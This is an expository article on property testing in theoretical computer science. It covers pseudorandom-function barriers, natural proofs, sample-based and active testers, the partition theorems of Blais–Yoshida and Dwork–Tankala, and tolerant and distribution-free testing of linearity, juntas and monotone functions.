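### 148 answers and 2^128 keys

The values of a keyed function give it away very quickly to a querier with unlimited computing power. Suppose the key has 128 bits and each answer is a single bit. The querier reads the function at 148 different inputs, computes what each of the 2^128 keys would have given there, and guesses "keyed" if some key matches every answer. A keyed function always has a match, namely its own key. A random function agrees with any one key on all 148 inputs with probability 2^(−148), so the chance that it matches at least one of them is at most

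2^128 · 2^(−148) = 2^(−20),

or about one in a million. If the querier could see all 128 bits of each value, two queries would be enough, with an error probability of at most 2^(−128).

The search covers about 3.4·10^38 keys. At a billion billion keys per second, it takes more than ten trillion years, and additional queries do not shorten it. After 148 answers, the data almost certainly fit only one of the two explanations, that the function is random or that it comes from one of these keys, but the querier cannot tell which. Pseudorandomness is the claim that no cleverer method usefully avoids the search.

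The same search gives a true tester for the property "equal to F_K for some key K", but it needs more queries. A tester has to reject every ε-far function, and at ε = 0.01 such a function can agree with some F_K on 99% of inputs. By the general bound for random sampling, 8,983 queries are enough. That is still a tiny fraction of the table, but the search again takes too much computing time.

Two probability distributions are statistically far apart if a querier with unlimited computing power can tell them apart from a sample. Here, the 148 answers of a keyed function can form only at most 2^128 of the 2^148 possible strings, so their distribution is very far from uniform. As Goldwasser describes, Goldreich proved in 1990 that there are pairs of distributions that are easy to sample and statistically far apart, yet indistinguishable to efficient algorithms, if and only if one-way functions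 exist.

The 128-bit figure is only an illustration. The definitions describe what happens as n grows, and Goldwasser notes that a one-way function may be entirely feasible to invert on, for example, 512-bit inputs. Confidence in a particular keyed function with 128-bit keys comes from failed attempts to break it.

### Circuits when computing is free

*Nearly Tight Bounds for Testing Function Isomorphism*, by Chakraborty, García-Soriano and Matsliah, proves without any cryptographic assumption that a tester for circuits of size s needs at least s^c queries for some constant c, even with unlimited computing power. Standard constructions give c = 1/8 or more. Diakonikolas and colleagues had previously proved a lower bound of only about log s. For s = 10^24 and c = 1/8, ignoring constant factors, the lower bound rises from about 80 queries to 1,000.

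The proof takes a single function f with a small circuit and renames its input variables at random, which does not change the size of the circuit. The aim is to show that a tester needs a number of queries proportional to the number of variables to tell the renamed function from a random one.

Two queries can often distinguish a function f with its variables renamed from a random function. Renaming doesn't move the all-zeros and all-ones inputs, and a random function agrees with f on both only a quarter of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore make every function return 0 unless the number of ones in the input is within √n of n/2, and compare the functions only on these middle layers. A random f would work there, but it would have no small circuit, so they choose f from a family that small circuits can compute and whose values on any polynomial-size set of inputs are independent.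 Random polynomials have a similar, weaker form of randomness.

This bound does not rule out an efficient tester, because s^(1/8) is polynomial in n whenever s is. The argument from pseudorandom functions does rule one out, but it relies on an assumption. Random sampling shows that the number of queries alone is not a serious barrier. With n = 100, s = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, about 2.9 billion random values of f, out of more than 10^30 in its table, are enough to determine whether some circuit of this size is close to f. However, the tester would then have to search for that circuit among up to 2^(42 million) candidates.

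### Three reasons why a test fails

A failed test can have quite different causes, and each has its own remedy.

| Obstacle | Example | Do more queries help? | Does more computing help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deviation is too rare | "Always 0" with one random exception among 2^100 inputs | Only in numbers close to 2^100 | No |
| The answers contain too little information | A polynomial of degree at most 50 modulo 101, or a random function, after 51 queries | Yes, 55 are enough | No |
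| The pattern is too costly to recognise | F_K with a 128-bit key, or a random function, after 148 one-bit answers | No | Yes, with about 2^128 trials |

The queries miss the single exception, as the 1/ε bound predicts. In the polynomial example, the deviation is spread over much of the table, but 51 queries reveal no evidence of it. With the keyed function, the querier has all the evidence it needs, but an efficient querier cannot use it.

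Whether an efficient querier can find an unpredictable deviation depends on how rare the deviation is. Let f return 1 when the first 20 bits of F_K(x) are all 0, and 0 otherwise. Then f differs from "always 0" on about one input in a million, and about 1.2 million random queries find such an input with probability 2/3. Because F_K is pseudorandom, no efficient querier can find one noticeably faster than by trying inputs one after another. If f required 100 zeros instead of 20, no efficient querier would be likely to see a 1.

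### When even the whole table does not help

A tester that reads all N = 2^n values of a function is not efficient in the earlier sense, but it may still run in time polynomial in N. Such a tester can detect a pseudorandom function with an n-bit key by trying all N keys. Sufficiently long keys prevent this search. Goldwasser states that if some one-way function takes time 2^(n^δ) to invert, for a constant δ > 0, then there are pseudorandom functions that pass every polynomial-in-N-time test on the whole table.

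To see why, let δ = 1/3, roughly the growth rate of the fastest factoring method she lists, and let n = 100. Suppose the family has keys of n^6 = 10^12 bits. If breaking it takes about 2^((10^12)^(1/3)) = 2^10,000 steps, then even an algorithm that runs for N^50 = 2^5,000 steps fails. This ignores the losses in converting one-way functions into pseudorandom ones. The key length is still polynomial in n, so the functions have polynomial-size circuits. The table has more than 10^30 entries, far more than enough to determine the 10^12-bit key.

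Razborov and Rudich used this idea in *Natural Proofs* (1994) to explain why it is so hard to prove that a given function needs large circuits. A proof that some problem in NP needs circuits of more than polynomial size would settle whether P = NP. One way to find such a proof is to look for a property of functions that satisfies three conditions:

- a random function has the property with probability at least 1/N^c, for some constant c;
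- an algorithm that reads the whole table can check the property in time polynomial in N;
- no function with small circuits has the property.

Razborov and Rudich call a property natural if it contains a part that meets the first two conditions, and useful if it meets the third. It is then enough to show that the problem has the property. But the algorithm in the second condition would also be a querier in the game. It would output "random" with probability at least 1/N^c when given a random function and never when given a keyed one. Sufficiently strong pseudorandom functions would rule out such a querier.

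The method works against weaker circuits, such as those with a fixed number of layers where each gate is an AND or OR of any number of inputs. If such a circuit is small and n is large, one can make its output constant by fixing most of its input bits and leaving a few free. For a random function on 100 bits, this is almost never possible with 10 bits left free. There are about 2^134 ways to fix the other 90, and in each case the remaining 1,024 values are all equal with probability only 2^(−1023). Almost all functions therefore have the property "no way of fixing 90 bits makes the function constant". Checking it means going through all 2^134 cases, which takes time polynomial in N. The parity of all the input bits also has this property, since flipping any free bit changes it, so small circuits of this kind cannot compute parity.

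*Natural Proofs* argues that the lower-bound proofs then known for explicit functions fit this pattern, apart from those for monotone circuits, which have no NOT gates. Under a hardness assumption, natural proofs cannot show that any function needs circuits of more than polynomial size when arbitrary gates and any number of layers are allowed. The paper also proves, without any assumption, that natural proofs cannot show that the discrete logarithm problem, finding x from g^x modulo a prime, needs circuits of exponential size. Such a proof would supply a test that breaks pseudorandom functions built on discrete logarithms, and hence smaller circuits for the problem itself. Aaronson, in *Arithmetic natural proofs theory is sought*, notes the irony that the lower bounds are hard to prove because very similar statements are true.

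The barrier depends on the first condition. With a slightly lower required probability, properties that meet the other two conditions provably exist. These properties don't work as a test, because a random function would almost never have them.

The result implies that, under the stronger assumption, no algorithm running in time polynomial in N can test whether a function has a small circuit, even if it reads the entire table.

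### Easy to test, hard to learn

Pseudorandom functions also prevent efficient learning. Goldwasser cites Kearns and Valiant's result that no efficient algorithm can learn a class containing a pseudorandom family, even if it chooses its queries. A learner could predict the function at new inputs, which Turing's challenge rules out. But a class can be hard to learn without looking random, and it can then still be testable. Goldreich and colleagues built such a class from trapdoor permutations in their 1998 work on testing and learning.

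A permutation of the n-bit strings maps each string to a different one. Suppose there is a permutation p_a for each n-bit string a, and that anyone who knows a can compute p_a(x) quickly. Inverting p_a is infeasible for an efficient algorithm that is given only a, but there is a secret piece of information, the trapdoor, that makes it easy. RSA is the best-known candidate, with the two primes as the trapdoor. The class consists of the functions

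f_a(x) = (a, the string y with p_a(y) = x).

Because of the trapdoor, each of these functions has a small circuit.

Testing is simple because each value includes the information needed to check it. The tester queries random inputs x and gets answers of the form (a, y). It rejects if any answer has p_a(y) different from x, or if two answers have different first parts. A function in the class always passes. A function at distance ε from the class usually fails. To see why, let a be its most common first part. If a appears with probability at least 1 − ε/2, then a random answer has first part a and a wrong y with probability at least ε/2, since otherwise the function would be closer than ε to f_a. If a appears less often, m answers all have the same first part with probability at most (1 − ε/2)^(m−1). For ε = 0.01, 221 queries are enough in both cases, whatever n is.

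A learner that reads values at random inputs must produce a function close to f_a, which means inverting p_a on most inputs. Suppose an efficient learner could do this. An attacker who knows only a could then run it without access to f_a, by choosing random strings y, computing x = p_a(y), and giving the learner each x with (a, y) as an example. These examples have the same distribution as real ones. Afterward, the attacker could evaluate the learner's output at the string it wants to invert, contradicting the assumption that p_a is hard to invert.

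The tester only has to check inverses, while the learner has to find them. The functions in this class return strings long enough to hold both a value and its proof. Goldreich and colleagues left open whether a similar class exists among functions with values 0 and 1.

### Testing from a list of examples can be NP-hard

Computing time can also make a class with a very simple definition hard to test. One example is the class of ORs of three ANDs, mentioned earlier as hard to test from random examples, when an unknown distribution supplies the examples and defines the distance. The proof by Goldreich and colleagues starts with a list of t inputs, each labeled 0 or 1. Deciding whether some function in the class fits all the labels is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

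A fast tester would decide whether some function in the class fits every label on the list. Let the unknown distribution be uniform over the t inputs on the list, set ε = 1/(2t), and give the tester examples drawn at random from the list. If such a function exists, the examples come from a function with the property, so the tester must accept with probability at least 2/3. If not, every function in the class disagrees with at least one label. The distance is then at least 1/t, which exceeds ε, so the tester must reject with probability at least 2/3. With 1,000 examples on the list, the tester would have to distinguish distance 0 from distance at least 0.001.

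The t examples determine the answer, so the obstacle, as with the keyed function, is the computation needed to recognise a pattern. The two results rest on different assumptions. They also differ in strength, since the cryptographic argument shows that an efficient tester fails on nearly every key, whereas NP-hardness shows only that some lists are hard. The NP-hardness result also depends on the freedom to choose the distribution and on the tester being unable to choose its queries. When distance is the fraction of all inputs on which two functions differ and the tester may choose its queries, implicit learning tests the same class in time polynomial in n for fixed ε.

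## What can be tested from random examples instead of chosen queries?

A sample-based tester receives examples, each a uniformly random input x with its label f(x), and must accept or reject based on these alone. It cannot choose its queries, so it cannot run the linearity test, which has to choose its third input.

A sample-based tester for linearity cannot succeed with many fewer than n examples, because the argument against two-query testers extends to longer lists of random inputs. If x is not a sum of earlier inputs, half of the parities that fit the earlier examples have f(x) = 0 and the other half have f(x) = 1. So as long as the inputs are linearly independent (none is a sum of others), the labels of a random parity have the same distribution as those of a random function.

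Random inputs usually stay linearly independent until there are almost n of them. The first i − 1 inputs have at most 2^(i−1) different sums, so the next input is one of these with probability at most 2^(i−1)/2^n. Summing over q inputs, the probability that they are dependent is less than 2^q/2^n. When they are independent, the values of a random parity on them are uniform random bits, just like those of a random function. For n = 100 and q = 98, the bound is 1/4, so a tester with 98 examples accepts a random parity and a random function with probabilities at most 1/4 apart, which is too small a gap for any tester. Alon, Hod and Weinstein (2013) use this argument in *On Active and Passive Testing* to show that testing linearity takes n examples, up to an additive constant.

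About n random examples are also enough, because the tester can first learn the parity and then check it. For n = 100, the chance that 110 random examples leave more than one candidate is below 1/1,000. Another 110 examples check the candidate at ε = 0.01, as in the test for "always 0". The total is 220 examples, compared with 111 chosen queries. For n = 1,000,000, the tester needs about a million random examples, while 111 chosen queries are still enough. Learning a parity from random examples also takes n plus a constant, so testing first would save almost nothing.

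The argument extends to polynomials of degree at most d over {0, 1} if we replace each input with a list of the values of all products of at most d input bits. For n = 100 and d = 2, there are 5,051 such products, including the constant 1. The lists for 929 random inputs are almost certainly linearly independent, so 929 examples are not enough to test whether a function has degree at most 2. For any fixed d, testing takes on the order of n^d examples, as learning does.

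### Choosing from a random pool

In *Active Property Testing*, Balcan, Blais and colleagues study a model between random examples and chosen queries. An active tester receives a large pool of unlabeled random inputs, of size polynomial in n, and may request labels for a few of them. The model is motivated by problems where the tester cannot make up inputs. For example, a researcher can run an expensive medical test on any patient in a database, but cannot find out whether the same patient would be ill at a different age or height.

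A pool helps greatly when it is likely to contain pairs of inputs that the tester wants to compare. For example, to test whether f depends only on the number of 1s in its input, the tester can compare f on two inputs with equally many 1s. For n = 10,000, two random inputs have equally many 1s with probability about 1/177, so a pool of about 20 random inputs is likely to contain such a pair. In general, a sample-based tester needs on the order of n^(1/4) labeled examples. An active tester picks out the matching pairs and needs only a constant number of labels.

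Unions of d intervals can be tested similarly. The function f takes a number between 0 and 1, and the tester checks whether f returns 1 exactly on a union of at most d intervals. It compares f at pairs of points less than δ = ε²/(32d) apart. A union of d intervals has at most 2d endpoints, so the two values differ with probability at most dδ if f has the property. Balcan and colleagues show that they differ with probability above dδ(1 + ε/4) if f is ε-far from every such union. The tester uses on the order of 1/ε⁴ labels, whatever d is. The bound is a constant times 32/ε⁴, which is 320,000 times that constant at ε = 0.1, so the test saves labels over learning only when d is very large.

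For linearity, the pool saves only a logarithmic factor. The tester needs a set of inputs that add up to 0, because a linear function's values on such a set also add up to 0. For n = 100, a pool has to contain about 20 billion random inputs before we can expect even one triple x, y, x + y. In smaller pools, we can expect only larger sets that add up to 0. For example, a million inputs of 1,000 bits contain more than 2^1000 different sets of 66 inputs, so two of these sets have the same sum. Cancelling their common members leaves at most 132 inputs that add up to 0. Every set of 25 inputs from this pool is almost certainly independent, so 25 labels are not enough.

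Alon and colleagues prove that, with a pool of polynomial size, testing linearity takes on the order of n/log n labels. A few long relations are enough, because errors accumulate in a long sum, so a function far from linear passes each check with probability not much above 1/2. The bound is on labels, not running time, and finding a short relation in the pool may take a long search.

For some classes, choosing which inputs to label from the pool does not reduce the order of the label count. Consider functions that copy one of the input bits, with n = 1,000,000. The labels of ten random inputs form a ten-bit string, and each of the million positions gives one such string. About 977 positions give each of the 1,024 possible strings, so the labels look like ten coin flips. Balcan and colleagues show that for large n this holds for every choice of up to (1/2)·log₂ n inputs from the pool. Alon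 and colleagues extend the bound to parities of exactly k bits, which require on the order of k log n labels.

The table lists these results for fixed ε, omitting constant factors. The rows with k assume that k is below log n/(10 log log n). The last row is for inputs with independent Gaussian coordinates and also omits logarithmic factors.

| Class | Chosen queries | Labels from a pool | Random examples | Learning |
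|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear functions | constant | n/log n | n | n |
| Parities of exactly k bits | k log k | k log n | k log n | k log n |
| k-juntas | k log k | at least k log n | at least 2^(k/2) + k log n | 2^k + k log n |
| Functions of the number of 1s | constant | constant | n^(1/4) | √n |
| Unions of d intervals | constant | constant | √d | d |
| Threshold functions of n numbers | constant | between n^(1/3) and √n | √n | n |

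The 2^(k/2) term for juntas also comes from the need to find a pair. Even a tester that knows which k variables matter can catch a violation only by finding two inputs that agree on those variables but have different function values. For k = 60, the probability that half a billion random examples include two inputs that agree on those variables is at most 1/8.

The test for threshold functions gets more out of each example by using it in many pairs. With the values of f written as ±1, the test estimates the average of f(x)·f(y)·⟨x, y⟩ over random pairs, where ⟨x, y⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. This sum typically has size √n, so averaging over independent pairs would require on the order of n examples, as many as learning the function takes. Balcan and colleagues instead average over all pairs within one sample, and show that √n examples are then enough, up to a logarithmic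 factor.

### Averages over a fixed partition

None of the classes in the table has a sample-based tester whose number of examples stays constant as n, k or d grows. Eric Blais and Yuichi Yoshida showed in 2019 that the properties with such testers are essentially those that are r-part symmetric for some constant r. A property is r-part symmetric if the inputs can be divided into r parts, chosen independently of f, so that the average of f on each part determines whether f has the property. Equivalently, rearranging the values of f within a part never changes whether f has the property.

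For example, random examples are enough to test whether f returns 1 at least as often on inputs that begin with 1 as on inputs that begin with 0. If f is 0.1-far from this property, its average on inputs that begin with 0 exceeds its average on inputs that begin with 1 by at least 0.2. The tester draws 500 examples, computes the average of f for each first bit, and accepts if the average for 0 is less than 0.1 above the average for 1. Each group almost certainly gets at least 200 examples, and the verdict is then wrong with probability at most 14%, whatever n is.

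*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2026) states a theorem of Blais and Yoshida that every k-part symmetric property has a sample-based tester using a number of examples polynomial in k/ε. Conversely, if a property P has a sample-based tester that uses m examples at distance ε, then P is contained in a symmetric property Q with at most 2^(2^(O(m))) parts, and every member of Q is within ε of P. P itself need not be symmetric. Here O(m) means at most a constant times m.

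Linearity is not close to any such property when the number of parts stays fixed. By Parseval's equality, only a few parities can be noticeably unbalanced on any sizeable part, so for large n some parity returns 1 on almost exactly half of each sizeable part. Randomly rearranging its values within the parts gives a function with the same averages that is almost certainly far from linear. Any symmetric property that contains the parity also contains this function. The symmetry of affine-invariant properties is different because changes of coordinates preserve relations such as the one between x, y and x + y, while rearranging values within a part destroys them.

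### Partitions that a small circuit can compute

The theorem of Blais and Yoshida does not bound computing time. Suppose the partition splits the inputs into two random halves. A few hundred examples are enough to compare the function's averages on the two halves, but deciding which half an input is in may take time exponential in n. The theorem's partition may be just as hard to compute, even if the original tester was fast.

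Dwork and Tankala prove a version that keeps track of circuit size. They say that a partition has complexity at most s if a circuit with at most s gates takes an input and outputs the number of its part. Their two theorems are:

- If P has a tester at distance ε that uses m examples and a circuit of size s, then some property Q contains P, has only members within ε of P, and is symmetric with at most 2^(2^(O(m))) parts and partition complexity at most 2^(O(m))·s.
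- If Q is k-part symmetric with partition complexity s, then Q has a tester that uses (k/ε)^(O(1)) examples and a circuit of size (k/ε)^(O(1))·s + (k/ε)^(O(k)).

For fixed m, k and ε, the circuits in both theorems have size at most a constant times s. So a small circuit can test a property from a constant number of examples exactly when the property is close to one that depends only on averages over a constant number of parts, where a small circuit can compute the parts.

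The second theorem has a short proof. The tester runs the classifying circuit on each example and estimates, for each part, the fraction of all inputs that lie in that part and have value 1. It rounds these estimates to multiples of ε/(4k) and looks them up in a table of the combinations close to those of some function in Q. If the table contains the estimates, f is within ε of Q, because we can rearrange the values of a function in Q within each part to match f as closely as possible. For two parts and ε = 0.1, the table has 81² = 6,561 entries. With 20 parts it has about 10^58, so the tester is efficient only for very few parts.

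A small circuit that recognises a part may still be hard to find. For example, suppose a part consists of the inputs on which a pseudorandom function with a particular key returns 1. A small circuit with the key built in recognises the part, but no efficient algorithm without the key can tell it from a random set.

### Replacing the function and the tester

The first theorem is harder to prove, because the proof must extract a simple partition from an arbitrary small tester T. The function f may be far more complicated than T. The proof replaces both f and T with simpler versions and shows that the acceptance probability barely changes.

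We replace f with a function f* that a small circuit can compute and that gives each input x a probability between 0 and 1. Instead of the true label f(x), the tester now receives a random label that is 1 with probability f*(x). Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved in 2009 that for any f and any size s, there is an f* with a circuit of size O(s) whose labels no circuit of size s can distinguish from the true ones, except with a small advantage δ. This theorem is known as the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma. To apply it to a tester T with m examples, we replace the labels one at a time. At each step, we fix everything else that T reads, which leaves a circuit no larger than T whose only input is one example with either a true or a random label. The m replacements together therefore change the probability of acceptance by at most 2mδ.

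T*, the replacement for the tester T, is a sum of consistency checks, each with a small positive or negative weight, cut off at 0 and 1. A consistency check compares the m labels with those of one fixed, simple function and returns 1 if all of them match. T* has to behave like T on labels from f*. We can compare the two by giving both testers coin flips as labels and looking only at the cases where the flips match the labels from f*. This happens with probability 2^(−m), so an error of γ in the comparison becomes an error of up to 2^m·γ in the acceptance probability. The proof therefore needs γ to be on the order of 2^(−m), and T* uses fewer than 2/γ² checks.

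Finally, restoring the true labels for T* changes the result by at most another 2mδ. In total, the expected output of T* differs from the acceptance probability of T by less than 1/6 if δ and γ are small enough. Let Q be the set of functions for which the expected output of T* is at least 1/2. Then Q contains every function with the property P, since T accepts these with probability at least 2/3, and no function that is ε-far from P, since T accepts those with probability at most 1/3.

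The partition comes from the checks in T*. With random inputs, the probability that all m labels match depends only on how often f returns 1 on the sets where one of the simple functions exceeds a fixed threshold. Each check uses at most m such sets. Grouping inputs by which of these sets they belong to gives the partition. It has small circuits because the functions in the checks do.

### Why the proof needs supersimulators

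The last replacement works only if T* cannot distinguish the labels of f* from those of f. The proof therefore has to build f* partly out of T*, which makes f* larger than T*. But T* must also agree with T in comparisons that involve f*, so it has to be indistinguishable from T even to circuits larger than T*. The regularity lemma guarantees this only for circuits somewhat smaller than T*.

Dwork and Tankala call an imitation of a function a supersimulator if circuits larger than the imitation can hardly tell the two apart. For a function g with values 0 and 1, the imitation is a randomised circuit h that takes an input x and outputs a random bit. A distinguisher receives a random x with either g(x) or the output of h on x, and has to guess which. The supersimulator lemma says that for every g, every k and every ε, there are a size s and a circuit h of size at most s such that no distinguisher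 of size up to s^k has an advantage above ε. The size s may depend on g but is at most n^(k^(O(1/ε²))). For k = 100 and ε = 1/10, every g has an imitation of polynomial size at most s that circuits of size up to s^100 cannot tell from g with an advantage above 10%.

Earlier work had given three arguments that an imitation must be larger than its distinguishers. One of them picks a function g that is slightly too complex for any circuit of size s to approximate. A circuit only slightly larger than s can then compute g and distinguish it from every imitation of size s. The lemma is consistent with this argument because it fixes g first and then looks for a suitable size, whereas the argument chooses g based on s.

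If g is a completely random function, a circuit that ignores x and tosses a fair coin is a good imitation, because no polynomial-size circuit can predict the values of g. If g instead has a circuit of size n^50 but looks random to all smaller circuits, the coin-tossing imitation fails against distinguishers of size n^100, which can compute g. In that case we choose s = n^50 and use g itself as the imitation.

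The proof starts with an h that always outputs 0. As long as some distinguisher of the permitted size succeeds, the construction uses it to correct h slightly. This also increases h's size, which permits larger distinguishers in the next step. Each correction reduces the average squared difference between h and g by a fixed amount. Because that difference is limited at the start and cannot fall below zero, the process stops after on the order of 1/ε² corrections, whatever g is. Dwork and Tankala note that the result was implicit in a 2021 theorem on algorithmic fairness by Dwork, Kim and others.

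The general bound on s can be as large as n^(10^300), the figure Dwork and Tankala give for k = 100 and ε = 1/10. Their testing theorem avoids this growth because T* only needs to withstand circuits slightly larger than itself. Each new check can also reuse the results of earlier ones, so it adds relatively few gates, and the partition's circuit stays within a factor of 2^(O(m)) of the tester's in size.

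### What a few random examples can reveal

For every small tester that uses m random examples, the proof gives a partition of the inputs, independent of f, such that the averages of f on the parts determine the tester's acceptance probability to within 1/6. If two functions have the same average on every part, their acceptance probabilities differ by less than 1/3, so the tester cannot accept one and reject the other with probability at least 2/3 each. Someone could therefore move all the 1s of f within a part onto important inputs, and the tester could not reliably detect the change.

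The restriction to very few examples is severe. For m = 5, the proof needs γ below 1/192, which allows up to 73,728 checks with five sets each, and so up to 2^368,640 parts. A partition with a part for every input is trivial, so with these constants the theorem is informative only for inputs longer than about 370,000 bits. In general, m can be at most on the order of log n. The two theorems match only if m is constant or grows extremely slowly, because the second theorem turns a number of parts that is double exponential in m into a double exponential number of examples.

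For larger samples, Dwork and Tankala prove weaker descriptions. One replaces the partition with a collection of templates, which are functions that take values between 0 and 1. If P has a tester that uses m examples and a circuit of size s, then the templates have circuits of size O(m²·s), and P is close to the set of functions that circuits of size s cannot distinguish from at least one template, up to an advantage of 1/(13m). This description remains meaningful for large m and s, as long as they grow more slowly than exponentially in n. The converse gives a tester that uses few examples but does not necessarily have a small circuit.

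Any sample-based tester that uses m examples, however much computing it does, can be replaced by one that uses O(m) examples and two fixed lists, of "good" and "bad" functions, with at most 2^(O(m)) functions in total. The new tester accepts if more good functions than bad ones fit the examples. For linearity, the good list can contain all 2^n linear functions and the bad list can be empty. The tester then accepts whenever some linear function fits all the examples, and slightly more than n examples are enough.

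The partition theorem also assumes that the inputs are uniformly random. Dwork and Tankala extend it to properties of distributions in which no outcome is more than 1/μ times as likely as under a known reference distribution. The number of parts becomes 2^((1/μ)^(O(m))), which grows quickly as μ shrinks and more concentrated distributions are allowed.

The theorem does not cover chosen queries. The three-query linearity test needs only a circuit of size proportional to n, yet no partition into a fixed number of parts describes linearity. A tester that can query f at x + y gets information about f that no fixed set of averages contains.

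## Do the tests survive noise, unknown input distributions and shifting answers?

The testers in earlier sections assume that a function with the property has it exactly, that every input counts equally, and that f does not change while the tester queries it. Dropping any one of these assumptions makes some properties much harder to test, but linearity remains easy in each case.

### Noise

A standard tester may reject a function that is linear except at one input. *Tolerant Property Testing and Distance Approximation* (Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld, 2004) defines a tolerant tester for two distances ε₁ < ε₂. It must accept every function within ε₁ of the property and reject every function that is ε₂-far from it, each with probability at least 2/3. Standard testing is the case ε₁ = 0. Tolerant testing is essentially the same task as estimating the distance from f to the property, since an estimate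 accurate to within less than half the gap between ε₁ and ε₂ is enough to distinguish the two cases.

A tester automatically tolerates a little noise if each of its queries, taken alone, is uniformly random. For example, if a function is at distance 0.1% from linear, the linearity tester with 111 queries hits an error with probability at most 11%, so it can distinguish this function from one at distance 1%.

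For a narrower gap, the tester can estimate how often a round rejects. Kopparty and Saraf note in *Tolerant Linearity Testing and Locally Testable Codes* that, for functions between commutative groups, this rate is within constant factors of the distance to linear. For 0/1-valued functions, the formula 3δ − 6δ² + 4s gives the rate much more precisely, because s is at most δ². A round rejects with probability at most 2.98% if f is within 1% of linear, and at least 3.22% if the distance is 1.1% or more. With 10,000 rounds, or 30,000 queries, a tester tells these cases apart about three times in four, whatever n is.

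*Tolerant Versus Intolerant Testing for Boolean Properties* (Fischer and Fortnow, 2006) constructs two properties that can be tested with a constant number of queries, but not tolerantly. One construction uses proofs that a verifier can check by reading a few bits. Suppose that 99% of a table consists of copies of a string from a property that is hard to test, and the other 1% is a checkable proof that the string belongs there. A standard tester can check the proof. A tolerant tester with ε₁ = 0.01 must also accept tables with a valid string and a ruined proof, so it has to test the hard property without a proof.

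### Juntas and monotone functions with noise

Juntas and monotone functions also become much harder to test. The table omits constants, and logarithmic factors in the exponents.

| Property | Distances ε₁ and ε₂ | Testers | Queries needed | Queries that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-juntas | 0.1 and 0.2 | non-adaptive | 2^√k | 2^√k |
| k-juntas | 0.01 and 0.49 | adaptive | no bound above polynomial known | 2^(k^(1/3)) |
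| k-juntas | 1/2 − 1/k and 1/2 − 1/(2k²) | adaptive | k^(log k) | 2^(k^(1/3)) |
| Monotone functions | two constants | non-adaptive | 2^(n^(1/4)) | 2^√n |

For k = 10,000, 2^√k is about 10^30 and 2^(k^(1/3)) is about three million. The standard tester needs on the order of k log k queries, or about 130,000.

*Mildly Exponential Lower Bounds on Tolerant Testers for Monotonicity, Unateness, and Juntas* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2023) proves the lower bounds in the first and last rows. Its hard functions for juntas divide the variables at random into control variables and action variables. Each setting of the control variables selects a separate small function of the action variables, drawn from one of two families. The two families look identical on any group of inputs within about √k flips of one another, but their functions differ in how balanced they are. This balance determines the distance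 to the nearest junta, because the closest function of the control variables takes the more common value for each setting.

To tell the families apart, a tester must query two inputs that agree on every control variable and differ in more than about √k action variables. If half the variables are control variables, two inputs that differ in r positions agree on every control variable with probability at most 2^(−r). A tester that fixes its queries in advance therefore needs about 2^√k pairs of inputs, and so about 2^(√k/2) queries. This argument does not cover adaptive testers, which could learn from earlier answers which variables are control variables.

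For monotonicity, random AND terms like those in the standard lower bounds replace the control settings, which lowers the exponent from 1/2 to 1/4. The tolerant tester with 2^√n queries works by learning the function. Far fewer queries are enough when the gap between the two distances is wide. Chen, De and colleagues cite a tester by Pallavoor and others that distinguishes distance ε from ε√n, up to logarithmic factors, with a number of queries polynomial in n and 1/ε.

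Nadimpalli and Patel (2024) prove the matching upper bound for non-adaptive junta testers in *Optimal Non-Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing via Local Estimators*. Their tester estimates how unbalanced f is once k variables are fixed, using its values within about √k flips of one random input. A much smaller neighbourhood would not be enough, because the majority function is balanced but constant on most neighbourhoods of radius 0.001√k.

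Chen, Patel and Servedio (2025), in *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions*, reduced the exponent to k^(1/3) with an adaptive tester, showing that adaptivity can reduce the number of queries by more than any polynomial factor. It may help further. Tal and Yuan (2026) point out in *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing* that the known lower bounds don't rule out an adaptive tester that distinguishes distances as far apart as 0.01 and 0.49 with polynomially many queries.

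Tal and Yuan's own lower bound, in the third row, applies to functions that a junta predicts only slightly better than a coin flip. For each setting of k secret variables, their hard functions return the same bit on every word of an error-correcting code and random values elsewhere. Any two codewords differ in many positions, so nearby inputs show no correlation, and a classical tester cannot find the secret variables by flipping a few bits. A quantum algorithm needs only polynomially many queries for the same distances, though its running time is exponential in k.

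Arora and colleagues study another kind of noise, in which every answer about a function of n real numbers may be off by a small amount, up to η. Their tester for linear functions with at most k nonzero coefficients uses about k log k + 1/ε queries, up to logarithmic factors. However, η must be smaller than the smallest nonzero coefficient divided by about (nk)², or a million when n = 100 and k = 10. Some restriction is unavoidable, because no tester can detect a coefficient whose effect is smaller than the error. For polynomials with few terms, their theorem requires η below 1/2^(2^n), which for n = 100 means answers accurate to more than 10^30 binary digits.

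### An unknown distribution over inputs

In distribution-free testing, the distance between two functions is the probability that they differ on an input drawn from an unknown distribution D. The tester may query any input and draw random inputs from D. This model matters when a function's errors fall on the inputs its users care about. If f is wrong on one input in a billion, but D picks those inputs half the time, the distance between f and the correct function is 1/2.

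Linear functions remain easy to test, because the corrector from the linearity section gives the right value at any x, including the inputs that D favours. The following tester is a variant of a three-query test that Kopparty and Saraf credit to Halevy and Kushilevitz. For ε = 0.01, it works as follows:

1. Run ten rounds of the ordinary linearity test on uniformly random inputs, and reject if any round fails. If f is at distance 5% or more from linear under the uniform distribution, this rejects it with probability above 3/4.
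2. Draw 122 inputs x from D. For each one, pick a uniformly random r, and reject if f(x) ≠ f(r) + f(x + r).

Suppose f is within 5% of a linear function g under the uniform distribution but 1%-far from linear under D. Then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least 1% of inputs x drawn from D. For each such x, f(r) + f(x + r) equals g(x) with probability at least 90%, so one check rejects with probability at least 0.9%. The probability that all 122 checks accept is below 1/3. The tester reads 396 values in total, for any n and any D.

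Juntas have a similar corrector. Let J be the set of relevant variables found so far, and let v(x) be the more common value of f when we keep the bits of x in J and choose the others at random. Since v depends only on J, it is a k-junta as long as J has at most k variables. So if f is ε-far from every k-junta under D, an x drawn from D has f(x) ≠ v(x) with probability at least ε. Each round draws x from D and replaces its bits outside J with random ones. When f(x) ≠ v(x), this changes the value of f at least half the time, and the binary search from Blais's tester then finds a new relevant variable. With k = 10, n = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, it takes at most 2,200 rounds on average to find 11 relevant variables, which proves that f is not a 10-junta.

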